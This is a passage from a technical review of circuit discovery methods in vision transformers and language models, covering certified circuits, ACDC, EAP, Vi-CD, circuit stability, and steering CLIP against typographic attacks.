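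The threshold $\tau$ is at least 0.5, and the certified circuit contains only the components certified as "in". The program estimates $p_u$ from a limited number of runs, so it certifies a component only if the component passes a statistical test. The test corrects for the thousands of components that the program checks at once, which keeps the chance of any false certificate below 0.1%.

The certificate covers a number of edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image. This number, the certified radius, is

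$$r = \lfloor\, \ln(1.5 - \tau) \,/\, \ln p_{\text{del}} \,\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from comparing a run of the method on the original set with a run on an edited set, using the same random deletions in both. If the deletions remove every edited image, both runs are left with the same images and give the same result. With $r$ edits, this happens with probability at least $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, so the edits can change $p_u$ by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. The formula gives the largest number of edits that cannot lower $p_u$ from above $\tau$ to below one half.

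With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the fraction is 5.67, so the radius is 5. Five edits can lower a selection probability of 0.95 by at most 0.41, to 0.54. Six edits could lower it to 0.48, and most runs would then leave the component out.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same under any edits within this radius, but their proof rules out only a component switching from in to out, or the reverse. It guarantees that most runs will still select a component that was certified as in. In the example, a neuron whose probability falls to 0.54 meets that condition, but with the threshold still at 0.95 the program would now call it undecided and drop it from the circuit. An undecided neuron could likewise rise above the threshold and join.

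### Results on shifted images

The vision experiments used ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, with 50 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes. In ResNet-101, the candidates were the 3,840 channels at the outputs of the four main stages. The underlying method scored channels by a gradient-based measure of relevance, by average activation, or by how highly they ranked on each image, then kept the top-scoring fraction in each stage.

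To test a circuit, the researchers set all other channels to zero and counted how often the network recognised the class. Besides ImageNet, they used four shifted test sets. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses and settings, ImageNet-C has artificially blurred images, and ImageNet-O shows objects from outside ImageNet's classes. The table gives percentages for ResNet-101, with the ordinary circuit before each arrow and the certified one after it:

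| Test set | Full network | Accuracy: relevance | Accuracy: activation | Accuracy: rank | Channels kept: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 → 95 | 80 → 82 | 81 → 82 | 70 → 34 |
| ImageNet-A | 7 | 60 → 94 | 20 → 36 | 24 → 28 | 40 → 34 |
| OOD-CV | 20 | 73 → 93 | 36 → 54 | 44 → 46 | 40 → 27 |
| ImageNet-C | 57 | 72 → 92 | 66 → 71 | 67 → 69 | 70 → 42 |
| ImageNet-O | 81 | 93 → 98 | 87 → 90 | 88 → 89 | 70 → 42 |

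On shifted images, the paper reports up to 56% higher accuracy with up to 41% fewer neurons, but these figures come from different test sets. The 56% is the relative gain from 60% to 94% accuracy on ImageNet-A, where the circuit shrank by only 15%. The 41% comes from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-O. Both figures also depend on scoring channels by relevance. When channels were scored by rank, certification added one to four percentage points. The researchers report a similar trend for ResNet-50, but in ViT-B/16 the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points.

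The accuracies need careful reading. Each circuit's accuracy is reported at the size that scored best on that test set, and the ImageNet row uses the same images for discovery and testing. OOD-CV covers only six of the classes. It's hard to say what a correct answer would be for ImageNet-O, since none of its objects belongs to an ImageNet class.

A bigger problem is that each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, as in Hu and colleagues' test, so a circuit can score well by favouring that class whatever the image shows. This probably helps explain how circuits with a third of the channels can get 94% on ImageNet-A when the full network gets 7%. Without a test on other classes, like the one Yu and colleagues ran on their reduced networks, the results don't show that certified circuits are better at recognising anything.

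Some evidence doesn't depend on these scores. For the class "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues also compared certification with a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs. The vote improved on the ordinary circuits, but certification improved on them much more, so the strict threshold adds a benefit beyond averaging, at least on this measure.

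### How many edits, and at what cost

All the vision results in the table use $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which gives a radius of 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one of 50 images. It doesn't cover replacing the crocodiles on land with crocodiles in water, which would change far more images.

A larger radius requires more deletions, and so more images to start with. With 50 images and a radius of 59, $p_{\text{del}}$ is 0.99, so many of the random subsets are empty, and accuracy fell noticeably. With 1,000 images per class, circuits certified for 59 edits still beat the ordinary ones on all five test sets. This guarantee is more useful, but it still covers changes to only about 6% of the images.

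Finding one ordinary circuit in ResNet-101 took about a second, and repeating the whole procedure 1,000 times took about 1,007 seconds. Anani and colleagues reduced this to 2.4 seconds by computing each image's scores once and reusing them for every subset. This works only if the score for a set can be calculated from the scores for single images. A method like FORCE, which recalculates its scores after each round of pruning, would have to repeat most of the computation for every subset.

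The version published at ICML 2026 also certifies edges. On three language tasks in GPT-2 Small, certified and ordinary edge circuits both reached perfect accuracy, but the certified ones had 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges. Nobody appears to have certified edges in a vision model. The vision experiments certify only nodes, so they provide no evidence about which connections matter.

### A cue in every photograph

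Random deletion can expose a cue that appears in only a few of the images. If three of the 50 crocodile photographs include a bird, many subsets will contain none of those three, and whether the circuit includes a bird neuron will depend on which photographs are drawn. But if all 50 photographs show crocodiles on land, every subset will too. The program may then select the mud neuron in nearly all 1,000 runs and certify it. A larger radius wouldn't help much, because the edits it covers still keep most of the original photographs.

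It also isn't obvious that a circuit should leave out misleading cues. Anani and colleagues treat removing them as a benefit, which it is if the circuit is meant to represent the concept "digital watch". But if the network uses hands and wrists to recognise watches, a circuit without them gives a worse account of the network. Someone looking for the graffiti shortcut in a freight car circuit would want the circuit to keep the graffiti feature.

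Certification also preserves any consistent error in the underlying method. If a gradient score misses the same saturated neuron on every image, the program will certify that neuron as outside the circuit.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every image within a small distance of the chosen ones. Anani and colleagues instead test whether the discovery method would choose the same components from a slightly altered set of images. The verification software limits the proofs to small vision models for now.

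### Several circuits for one job

Instability may come from the network itself, as well as from faults in the method or the images. The network may contain several circuits that can do the same job, and small changes in the examples may determine which one the method finds.

Hadad and colleagues give a toy example of a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. XOR, written $\oplus$, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The network's six nodes hold, in order, $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and a constant 0. The network combines all six values with XOR. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so the repeated values cancel and the output is $x_2$.

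The first node alone gives the right answer. So do the second and fourth together, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and so do the third and fifth. These three circuits share no nodes, and each is correct for every possible input, so more examples could never show which is the real one.

Trained language models can behave similarly. Chen and colleagues, who found the two GPT-2 circuits that shared only 96 edges, also ran their search 20 times on the same task, which was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They discouraged overlap between the circuits, which averaged about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, compared with 20 edges when overlap wasn't penalized. With another discovery method, changing only the names in the prompts changed the circuit.

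Different edges may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but edges found only in the circuit for one group of words helped almost as much with the others. In the largest model, repeated searches with words from the same group produced circuits that shared as little as 21% of their edges, yet each worked about equally well on the other searches' test data.

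These two studies define a common core differently, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether one exists. The edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in all five of their conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model but the smallest. How much accuracy a core recovers can therefore depend heavily on whether an edge must appear in every condition or only in most of them.

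With $\tau = 0.95$, certification comes close to requiring that a component appear in every run. Suppose either of two neurons can do a job, and a pruning program keeps whichever one it happens to test last. If each survives in half of the runs, both are left undecided, and the certified circuit includes neither. The risk is smaller for the rankings that Anani and colleagues used on vision models, because these rankings score each channel separately and can keep both.

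Another possibility is that the network does use different circuits for different examples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found circuits in GPT-2 Small for single sentences from a subject-verb agreement task. The sentences followed several templates, and their circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap. Averaging over all the sentences would mix the two groups. Some of the instability was noise, since a more accurate gradient score often made circuits from resampled data more alike and never made them clearly less alike. As Méloux and colleagues caution, unstable circuits don't by themselves prove that several valid circuits exist.

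### How much of this applies to vision

Most of these studies examine edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, whereas most vision methods select neurons or channels. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is closer to the vision work because it tests groups of 12 neurons, though in small language models. One prompt amounts to asking who the villain is in the film whose hero is Simba. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the hero changes the answer from "Scar" to "Simba".

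Twelve neurons form only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz calls that finding exploratory. A vision method that selects a dozen neurons and shows that they matter could easily have found only one of several sufficient sets.

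In another of Yavuz's experiments, a group of neurons seemed important only because of how the test removed them. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but replacing their values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activation for every question, so they carried no detectable information about the country. Many experiments on vision circuits rely on zeroing, including the tests of the ResNet circuits above and those of Kwon and colleagues. Substituting values from images of other classes would show whether those neurons carry information specific to the class.

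Vision transformers, like language models, have a residual stream with many routes between any two distant blocks, so they probably also allow many different edge circuits for one behaviour. This argument is weaker for convolutional networks without skip connections, where signals must pass through every layer in turn. Even in these networks, other sets of kernels might have worked as well as Hamblin and colleagues' 13.

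The number of valid circuits also depends on how strict the test is. Choosing between two names is an easy test that many small subgraphs may pass. When Chen and colleagues used a pruning method that had to preserve the model's probabilities for all possible next words, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.34. When the method only had to get the task right, the lowest overlap was 0.064. Preserving a network's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes should therefore leave fewer valid circuits than preserving its answer for one class.

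To find out why circuits from two sets of images differ, researchers need to test each circuit on both sets. Suppose one circuit comes from photographs of crocodiles on land and the other from photographs of crocodiles in water. If both circuits work equally well on both sets, and neither classifies other animals as crocodiles, the differences between them probably don't matter. If each works only on its own set, the network may recognise the two kinds of photograph in different ways. Anani and colleagues did part of this by testing their ImageNet circuits on the shifted images. They also searched for new circuits using the shifted images, and the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than the ordinary ones did. But they compared the new circuits with the originals only by overlap, which can't show whether circuits with different components compute the same thing.

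## Circuits defined by connections in vision transformers

In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues published Vi-CD (Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery), which tests the edges of a vision transformer one at a time and keeps those that matter for a class. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Vi-CD adapts a method that researchers have used since 2023 to search for circuits in language models.

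### Testing edges in language models

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original method, ACDC, which needs pairs of inputs. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should choose an ending above 17. The corrupted version of such a sentence has a start year ending in 01, so it gives no reason to prefer one ending over another.

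ACDC starts at the output node and works back towards the input. It takes a node's incoming edges one by one, replaces what each carries with its value from the corrupted sentence, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the extra change is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, it restores the original value. On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

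Each of ACDC's decisions depends on the earlier ones. If two edges back each other up, ACDC drops the one it tests first, because the other compensates, and then keeps the second. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, the order in which ACDC tested a node's inputs changed the result. They also found that ACDC tends to miss components that work against the right answer and is very sensitive to its settings. The threshold applies to each removal separately, so hundreds of small losses can add up.

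Running the model once per edge is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) presented in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of corrupting every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of the sending node $u$ on the clean input, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted input, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the receiving node $v$. EAP keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, it matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did. But in a small model, its estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

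EAP fails where the gradient is flat, as in the saturated unit that outputs 1 for any input above 1. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. Their method, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), gives an edge the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

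where $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ is the corrupted one, and $m$ is the number of steps, usually five. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on many tasks more so. Circuits chosen by actually patching each edge were sometimes better than both.

### Painting out the object

Corrupting a photograph is harder than changing a word in a sentence, so Żukowska and colleagues used the ForAug dataset, in which a program cuts the object out of an ImageNet picture and fills the gap with plausible background. For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 pairs of original and corrupted pictures, all from photographs that the model classifies correctly.

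The program runs the model on the painted-out photograph and stores every node's output. It then runs the original photograph, and each node $v$ receives

$$x_v = \sum_{u \to v}\big[\,k_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - k_{uv})\, z'_u\,\big]$$

where $k_{uv}$ is 1 if the circuit keeps the edge from $u$ to $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. The stored value is $z'_u$. As Hanna and colleagues point out for the same formula, $z_u$ is the sender's output in the current run, so it already reflects any edges removed further upstream. With every edge kept, the model behaves as it does on the original photograph, and with every edge removed it behaves as it does on the painted-out one.

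Suppose an MLP block adds up the outputs of two heads. One outputs 3 when the zebra is there and 1 when it isn't, and the other outputs 2 either way because it responds to grass. Removing the first edge lowers the sum from 5 to 3, while removing the second leaves it at 5. If removing an edge changes the logit for "zebra" by less than a threshold, the program leaves that edge out of the circuit. (A sentence in the appendix has this rule the other way round, presumably by mistake, since a program that followed it would keep the edges that don't matter.)

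Żukowska and colleagues designed Vi-CD to leave out edges like the one that carries information about grass, because they wanted circuits for objects, without misleading background cues. Vi-CD therefore can't reveal when a model uses the background as a shortcut. A model might recognise koalas partly by the eucalyptus around them, but both photographs contain the leaves, so an edge that carries only evidence of leaves looks useless and is removed. The removed edges still carry that evidence while the researchers test the circuit, so the eucalyptus may contribute to a koala circuit's accuracy.

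ACDC compares whole sets of predictions, whereas Vi-CD measures only the effect on the target class. If the target is "zebra", Vi-CD would leave out an edge that lowers the logit for "horse" without affecting "zebra", even if removing that edge makes the model answer "horse". The researchers set the threshold separately for each class, aiming for the smallest circuit that kept over 80% of the model's performance. In the ImageNet classifier ViT-B, the thresholds range from 0.016 to 0.072.

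### How many edges there are

In the usual graph, each head has its own incoming edges, but Vi-CD gives all the heads in an attention block one shared input node. Removing an edge into that node changes what all 12 heads receive. A circuit can show that a particular head in layer 3 sends output to the attention block in layer 7, but not which of the 12 heads there uses it. Each edge also covers every image position at once. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, the open version of CLIP used in the experiments, an edge carries 50 vectors of 768 numbers each.

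The shared nodes make the graph much smaller. The following totals are reconstructed from the architecture, not taken from the paper. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, each layer adds 13 nodes, so $1 + 13(\ell - 1)$ nodes come before layer $\ell$, including the input. Summing over the layers gives 870 edges into the attention blocks. Each MLP block also receives edges from the 12 heads in its own layer, so the MLP blocks receive $870 + 144 = 1{,}014$ edges in total. The output receives 157.

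| Inputs to attention | Edges into attention | Edges into MLP blocks | Edges into output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per block | 870 | 1,014 | 157 | 2,041 |
| One per head | 10,440 | 1,014 | 157 | 11,611 |
| Three per head | 31,320 | 1,014 | 157 | 32,491 |

The last row counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it extracts. The row's total equals the number Hanna and colleagues give for GPT-2 Small, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads.

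A circuit with 10% of the edges therefore has about 204 edges in Vi-CD's graph, 1,161 in a graph with one input per head, and 3,249 in the graph common in language-model work. The percentages can be compared within the paper, because all the methods use the same graph, but not with percentages from GPT-2. Including the 144 fixed links from the shared nodes to their heads would also raise the total for Vi-CD's graph to 2,185.

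It is also unclear what Żukowska and colleagues mean by limiting each run to 900 "visited nodes", since the graph has only 170 nodes, even counting the 12 shared inputs. If the limit refers to tested edges, a run would stop before testing half of the graph's edges.

### Smaller circuits than the gradient methods find

In ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. If Vi-CD used 8%, for example, EAP-IG would have needed about 80%. EAP did barely better than removing edges at random, and using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference to EAP-IG. The pattern in OpenCLIP was similar.

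Vi-CD does better partly because it tests each edge in a network that has already lost others, which resembles the network in the final evaluation. EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as though it were the only one removed. Noisy gradients may explain much of the remaining difference. Kim and colleagues' feature circuits became much more faithful once the team corrected for this noise. The gradient methods that Żukowska and colleagues tested had no such correction, so the comparison doesn't show how small a circuit a better gradient method could find.

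As in many of the node-based studies, the accuracy figures come from images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always favoured that class would score well. This risk remains, but it is smaller here than when researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, because the removed edges carry normal values from a real photograph.

In a further experiment, the researchers combined the circuits of two classes from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and tested the combination on images of both. They report that the combined circuits could tell the two classes apart without extra training. A combination that always favoured one class would have been wrong on half of the images.

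### Corgis, rifles and shared edges

Circuits for related classes shared more edges. The circuits for Pembroke and Cardigan corgis overlapped much more with each other than with the revolver circuit, which was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. The pattern also held for core edges, the ones found in every repeated search for a class's circuit. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that the model reuses pathways for similar categories.

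They also searched for circuits that distinguish two given classes and compared the edges with those in each class's own circuits. Most of the edges appeared in the circuits of both classes, which fits the idea of reuse. But the comparison counts an edge as part of a class's circuit if any of the repeated searches for that class found it, and this pooled set is larger than any single circuit, so a match is more likely. Edges that two unrelated classes share may also do general processing that every class needs.

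The same worry arises in language models, where *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks. With circuits chosen by EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. The choice of method also had a large effect on overlap, measured as the nodes two circuits share divided by all the nodes in either. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits that overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

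Those circuits are lists of nodes. Circuits made of edges may be more specific to a task, because two tasks can use the same head through different connections. Researchers could test this in a vision model by cutting the edges in the corgi circuit and checking whether the model still recognises revolvers.

### Steering CLIP away from written words

To protect CLIP from typographic attacks, Żukowska and colleagues first found circuits for 13 words that often fool it, such as "espresso" and "orange". They used the image with the word in place of the original photograph, and the same image without the word in place of the painted-out one. The edges that remain should be the ones that carry the text's effect.

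The defence doesn't delete these edges. For each sending node, the researchers took the average difference between its outputs with and without the text, separately at every image position. This gives a direction $v$ that represents the text. When the model processes a new image, the program changes the node's output $h$ to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

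The number $c$ measures how much of the text direction the output contains. Because of the ReLU, the program can only subtract this direction, and the strength $\alpha$ scales the amount. If $c$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 1, the program subtracts $2v$, which removes the text component. The formula changes the sender's output, so the change also affects nodes that the circuit doesn't connect to that sender, unless the program applies it separately along each edge.

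The results are averages over the attack words, in percent, with the ordinary model before each arrow and the steered one after it:

| Attack | Model names the written word | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large text | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small texts | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Text along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

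The researchers report results at the strength that cuts successful attacks by 90%, so the first column must show a drop of about that size if the method can reach it. The accuracy lost on clean images at that strength is more informative. It is 1.2 to 1.4 points for large and small text, which is a good result, and about seven points for border text. Rajaram and colleagues reported a large gain from removing a text circuit from CLIP, but they gave no figure for clean images to compare with these.

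The unsteered model names the written word in 39% of cases in all three rows, but the attacks' success rates differ in a separate appendix table. For the 12 words with individual results, they average 39% for large text, 61% for small texts and 67% for border text. This may be because the researchers tested all three defences on images with large text, and the rows differ only in which images they used to find the circuits. If so, the results don't show how well the defence works against small or border text.

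The comparison with other edges is convincing because steering the same number of randomly chosen edges reduced the attacks much less. With edges from outside the circuit, the attacks' success rate barely fell until the model's accuracy had dropped badly, and strong steering up to the middle layers even raised the success rate. Steering only the circuit's edges in early layers reduced the attacks substantially, which suggests that the model starts to pass on information about the text early.

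### Captions about weapons

Żukowska and colleagues also tried steering on RoCOCO, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the right caption for an image. Some captions contain an inserted word for something dangerous, such as a weapon, and the benchmark measures how often the model retrieves one of these for a harmless image. The researchers used the circuits for "assault rifle", "revolver" and "rifle", and left the captions and the text half of the model unchanged.

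Steering a circuit's edges lowered the rate of dangerous captions from 11.68% to between 4.86% and 5.69%, depending on the circuit. But steering equally large random sets of edges lowered it to about 9%, so about two fifths of the improvement doesn't depend on having the right circuit.

In ordinary retrieval, the share of images for which the right caption ranked first rose from 40.4% to between 42.0% and 43.5%. It also rose with random edges, to between 41.5% and 42.0%, so most of the gain may come from steering in general.

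### Twenty searches for one class

To test how stable the circuits are, the researchers ran the search 20 times for each Imagenette class, each time with a different sample of 128 images. Two circuits for the same class typically had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, which for circuits of 200 edges means 150 to 178 shared edges. This overlap is higher than the average Méloux and colleagues found in language models, though they used a different search method.

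Żukowska and colleagues report a stable core of edges, with 34.5% of "all edges" appearing in at least nine out of ten runs. If each circuit contains less than 10% of the full graph's edges, at most about 11% of the graph's edges could appear that often. Either the circuits in the stability test were several times larger than the sparsest ones, or the percentage counts only edges that appeared in at least one run.

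Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both models, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs. The circuits are therefore least reliable in showing how information moves between positions, such as from the patch with the zebra's head to the class token.

The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the model. They argue that several overlapping subgraphs can do the same job, so a search should produce a distribution over plausible circuits instead of one true circuit. The search itself may add to the variation, since an early choice between two similar edges affects every later test. Circuits became more alike as the number of images rose from 8 to 128, which suggests that some of the variation is sampling noise. This trend doesn't rule out redundancy, because with more images the search would also choose more consistently between two edges that can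 substitute for each other.

Chen and colleagues tested redundancy more strictly in GPT-2 by penalising the search for reusing edges. One of their circuits had only three edges, and they could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three. But one circuit does not necessarily take over when another is removed. When they removed one of their two nearly separate circuits, 93% of the other's edges remained, yet the network did no better than guessing between the two names. Nobody seems to have done either experiment on a vision transformer. The overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 shows how much circuits vary when the search has no penalty for reusing edges, but not how different two working circuits could be.

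### The cost of testing every edge

The main limitation that Żukowska and colleagues acknowledge is the amount of computation Vi-CD needs, because it has to patch every edge at least once. With 2,041 edges and 128 images, one circuit takes about 261,000 passes through the model, and 20 circuits take over five million. With a separate input for each head, the number would be nearly six times as high. ViT-Huge, which has 32 layers of 16 heads, would have about 18,000 edges even with shared inputs, and each pass would take much longer.

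Syed and colleagues advise using EAP as a first filter, which would save most of this work in a language model. This looks riskier in a vision transformer, since EAP did hardly better than chance on ViT-B and might discard edges that the circuit needs. EAP-IG, or a method with corrected gradients, would be a more sensible filter.

A Vi-CD circuit also doesn't show what information its edges carry. The researchers propose looking inside each edge for the neurons that carry the most interpretable information. They also suggest studying tasks other than classification, how circuits develop during training, and whether their structure predicts how well a model performs on unfamiliar images.

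### Work since April 2026

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have rerun or extended Vi-CD, so its results come from one paper and two models of similar size. In October, Ding and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability for vision transformers as "still emerging". Other recent work on connections in these models mostly studies links between learned concepts instead of between heads and MLP blocks. For instance, *Inside the Visual Mind* (2026) presents a toolbox for reading and steering vision transformers through circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

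Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, built circuits from cross-layer transcoders for CLIP, DINO and an ImageNet classifier. As with other transcoders, a link between two concepts starts as a fixed product of stored weights. Concepts that are rarely active together can still have a large weight between them, so they multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both concepts are active. A weight of 2 between concepts active together in 1% of cases becomes 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a weight of 0.5 between concepts active together in 20% of cases.

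To test these links, the researchers replaced the activations of the ten upstream concepts with the strongest links in a class's circuit with average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, DINO's from 76% to 62%, and the classifier's from 70% to 44%. Removing random concepts had little effect. When the researchers ranked concepts by the raw weights alone, CLIP's accuracy fell only to 48%, and when they ranked them by coincidence alone, it fell only to 50%. The experiment gives the links some support, but the support is indirect because the researchers removed concepts rather than connections.

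Unlike Vi-CD, this method can be used to look for background shortcuts. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often suggests the wrong type of bird, Chen, Li and Peng report an 11.0% improvement over existing methods after suppressing the misleading concepts.

In September, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) partly answered Żukowska and colleagues' question about unfamiliar images. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, they extracted a circuit for each class in different styles of image, such as photographs and drawings, and compared the circuits as graphs, using both nodes and edges. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in two styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

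They calculated the score for 48 trained models, some of them vision transformers, without using the style reserved for testing. The models' ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on that style. The best of three common measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. If the result holds up, the overlaps that Żukowska and colleagues measured within and between classes could help predict where a model will fail before anyone knows what the individual edges carry.

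## Do neuron-level methods leave out the flow of information?

In the paper that presents Vi-CD, Żukowska and colleagues say that research on language models selects connections, whereas earlier vision methods select neurons, channels or features. They accept that the vision methods find components that matter, but object that the resulting circuits "do not capture how information flows between them".

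In principle, there is a strong case that neuron-level methods leave out the flow of information. Removing a node removes everything it does. If one attention head helps to recognise both corgis and revolvers, zeroing it damages both, and the experiment can't show which of its connections served which class. A list of nodes also doesn't specify which connections between them belong to the circuit. Ten channels in one convolutional layer and ten in the next are connected by 100 kernels, each of which can be included or left out, so $2^{100}$ different circuits fit the same list.

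An edge method can cut one connection while the components at both ends keep working. Żukowska and colleagues expect this to separate the different functions of polysemantic neurons. They also expect it to make tests of faithfulness more precise, because a circuit can leave out a connection without losing a whole component.

### Two networks with the same node scores

Two small networks, P and Q, each have two inputs, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and two neurons, $h$ and $k$, whose sum is the output. In P, $h$ copies $a$ and $k$ copies $b$. In Q, $h$ copies $b$ and $k$ copies $a$.

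| Removed | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| $a$, $b$, $h$ or $k$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ and $h$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ and $k$ | 0 | 1 |

Removing any single node has the same effect in P as in Q. Activation times gradient doesn't distinguish the networks either, since every node scores 1. A program that ranks nodes by their effect on the output will therefore produce the same list for both.

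More images help only if the program analyzes them separately. On an image where $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, $h$ is active in P and $k$ is active in Q. But most programs average each node's scores over the images, and if $a$ and $b$ occur equally often, the averages are the same for P and Q.

An experimenter can still tell P from Q without cutting any edges. One way is to remove $a$ and measure $h$, which falls to 0 in P and stays at 1 in Q. Kwon and colleagues use this method when they silence a neuron and record the next layer. Another way is to remove two nodes together, as in the last two rows of the table.

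Testing every pair of ViT-Base's 36,864 MLP neurons would mean removing about 680 million pairs. An unexpected joint effect also doesn't prove that two nodes are connected, because two neurons that compensate for each other's removal produce one even if neither feeds the other.

The joint attribution score that Wang and colleagues use to find neuron paths does distinguish the two networks, but it gives the wrong pair a higher value. Suppose the search has chosen $a$ in network P and now has to add $h$ or $k$. The score multiplies the sum of the chosen activations by the sum of their gradients. Adding $h$ means setting it directly, so $a$ can no longer affect the output and its gradient is zero. The score is then $(1 + 1) \times (0 + 1) = 2$. If the search adds $k$ instead, $a$ still affects the output through $h$, and the score is $(1 + 1) \times (1 + 1) = 4$. The search would therefore choose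 $k$, even though $a$ doesn't feed it. In a real transformer, a neuron affects the output by many routes, so blocking one of them should matter much less.

### What cutting one connection can separate

Now suppose that a neuron $s$ adds up $a$ and $b$, and a second neuron $u$ copies $a$:

| Removed | $s$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron $s$ | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Connection from $a$ to $s$ | 1 | 1 |

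Removing $s$ also removes $b$'s contribution, and removing $a$ also silences $u$. Only cutting the connection from $a$ to $s$ removes just what $a$ contributes to $s$. If $a$ detects terriers and $b$ detects metal cylinders, $s$ is like the polysemantic channel that Hamblin and colleagues separated by pruning kernels.

A list of edges, unlike a list of nodes, shows which node feeds which, but it doesn't show which incoming signal leaves a node by which outgoing edge. Suppose $s$ sends its value to two more neurons, $x$ and $y$, and we want to stop the signal from $a$ reaching $x$ but not $y$. Cutting the connection from $a$ to $s$ stops the signal from reaching either neuron. Cutting the connection from $s$ to $x$ also stops the signal from $b$ to $x$. We have to intervene on the whole path from $a$ through $s$ to $x$.

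### What earlier methods do with links

The next table covers what each method does in its vision experiments. "Cuts links" includes replacing what a link carries.

| Method | Scores links | Selects links | Cuts links | Follows connections that skip layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand reading (Olah and colleagues) | Yes, from stored weights | Yes, by eye | No | InceptionV1 has none |
| Kernel pruning (Hamblin and colleagues) | Yes, by effect on one channel | Yes | Yes, all those outside the circuit | AlexNet, the main test case, has none |
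| *PURE* | Yes, into one neuron | No, clusters the scores | No | No |
| Cross-layer attribution (Rajaram and colleagues) | Yes | No, selects neurons | Yes, in groups and along paths | No |
| Granular Concept Circuits (Kwon and colleagues) | Yes, by silencing the sender | Yes | Yes, in one ResNet-50 block | No |
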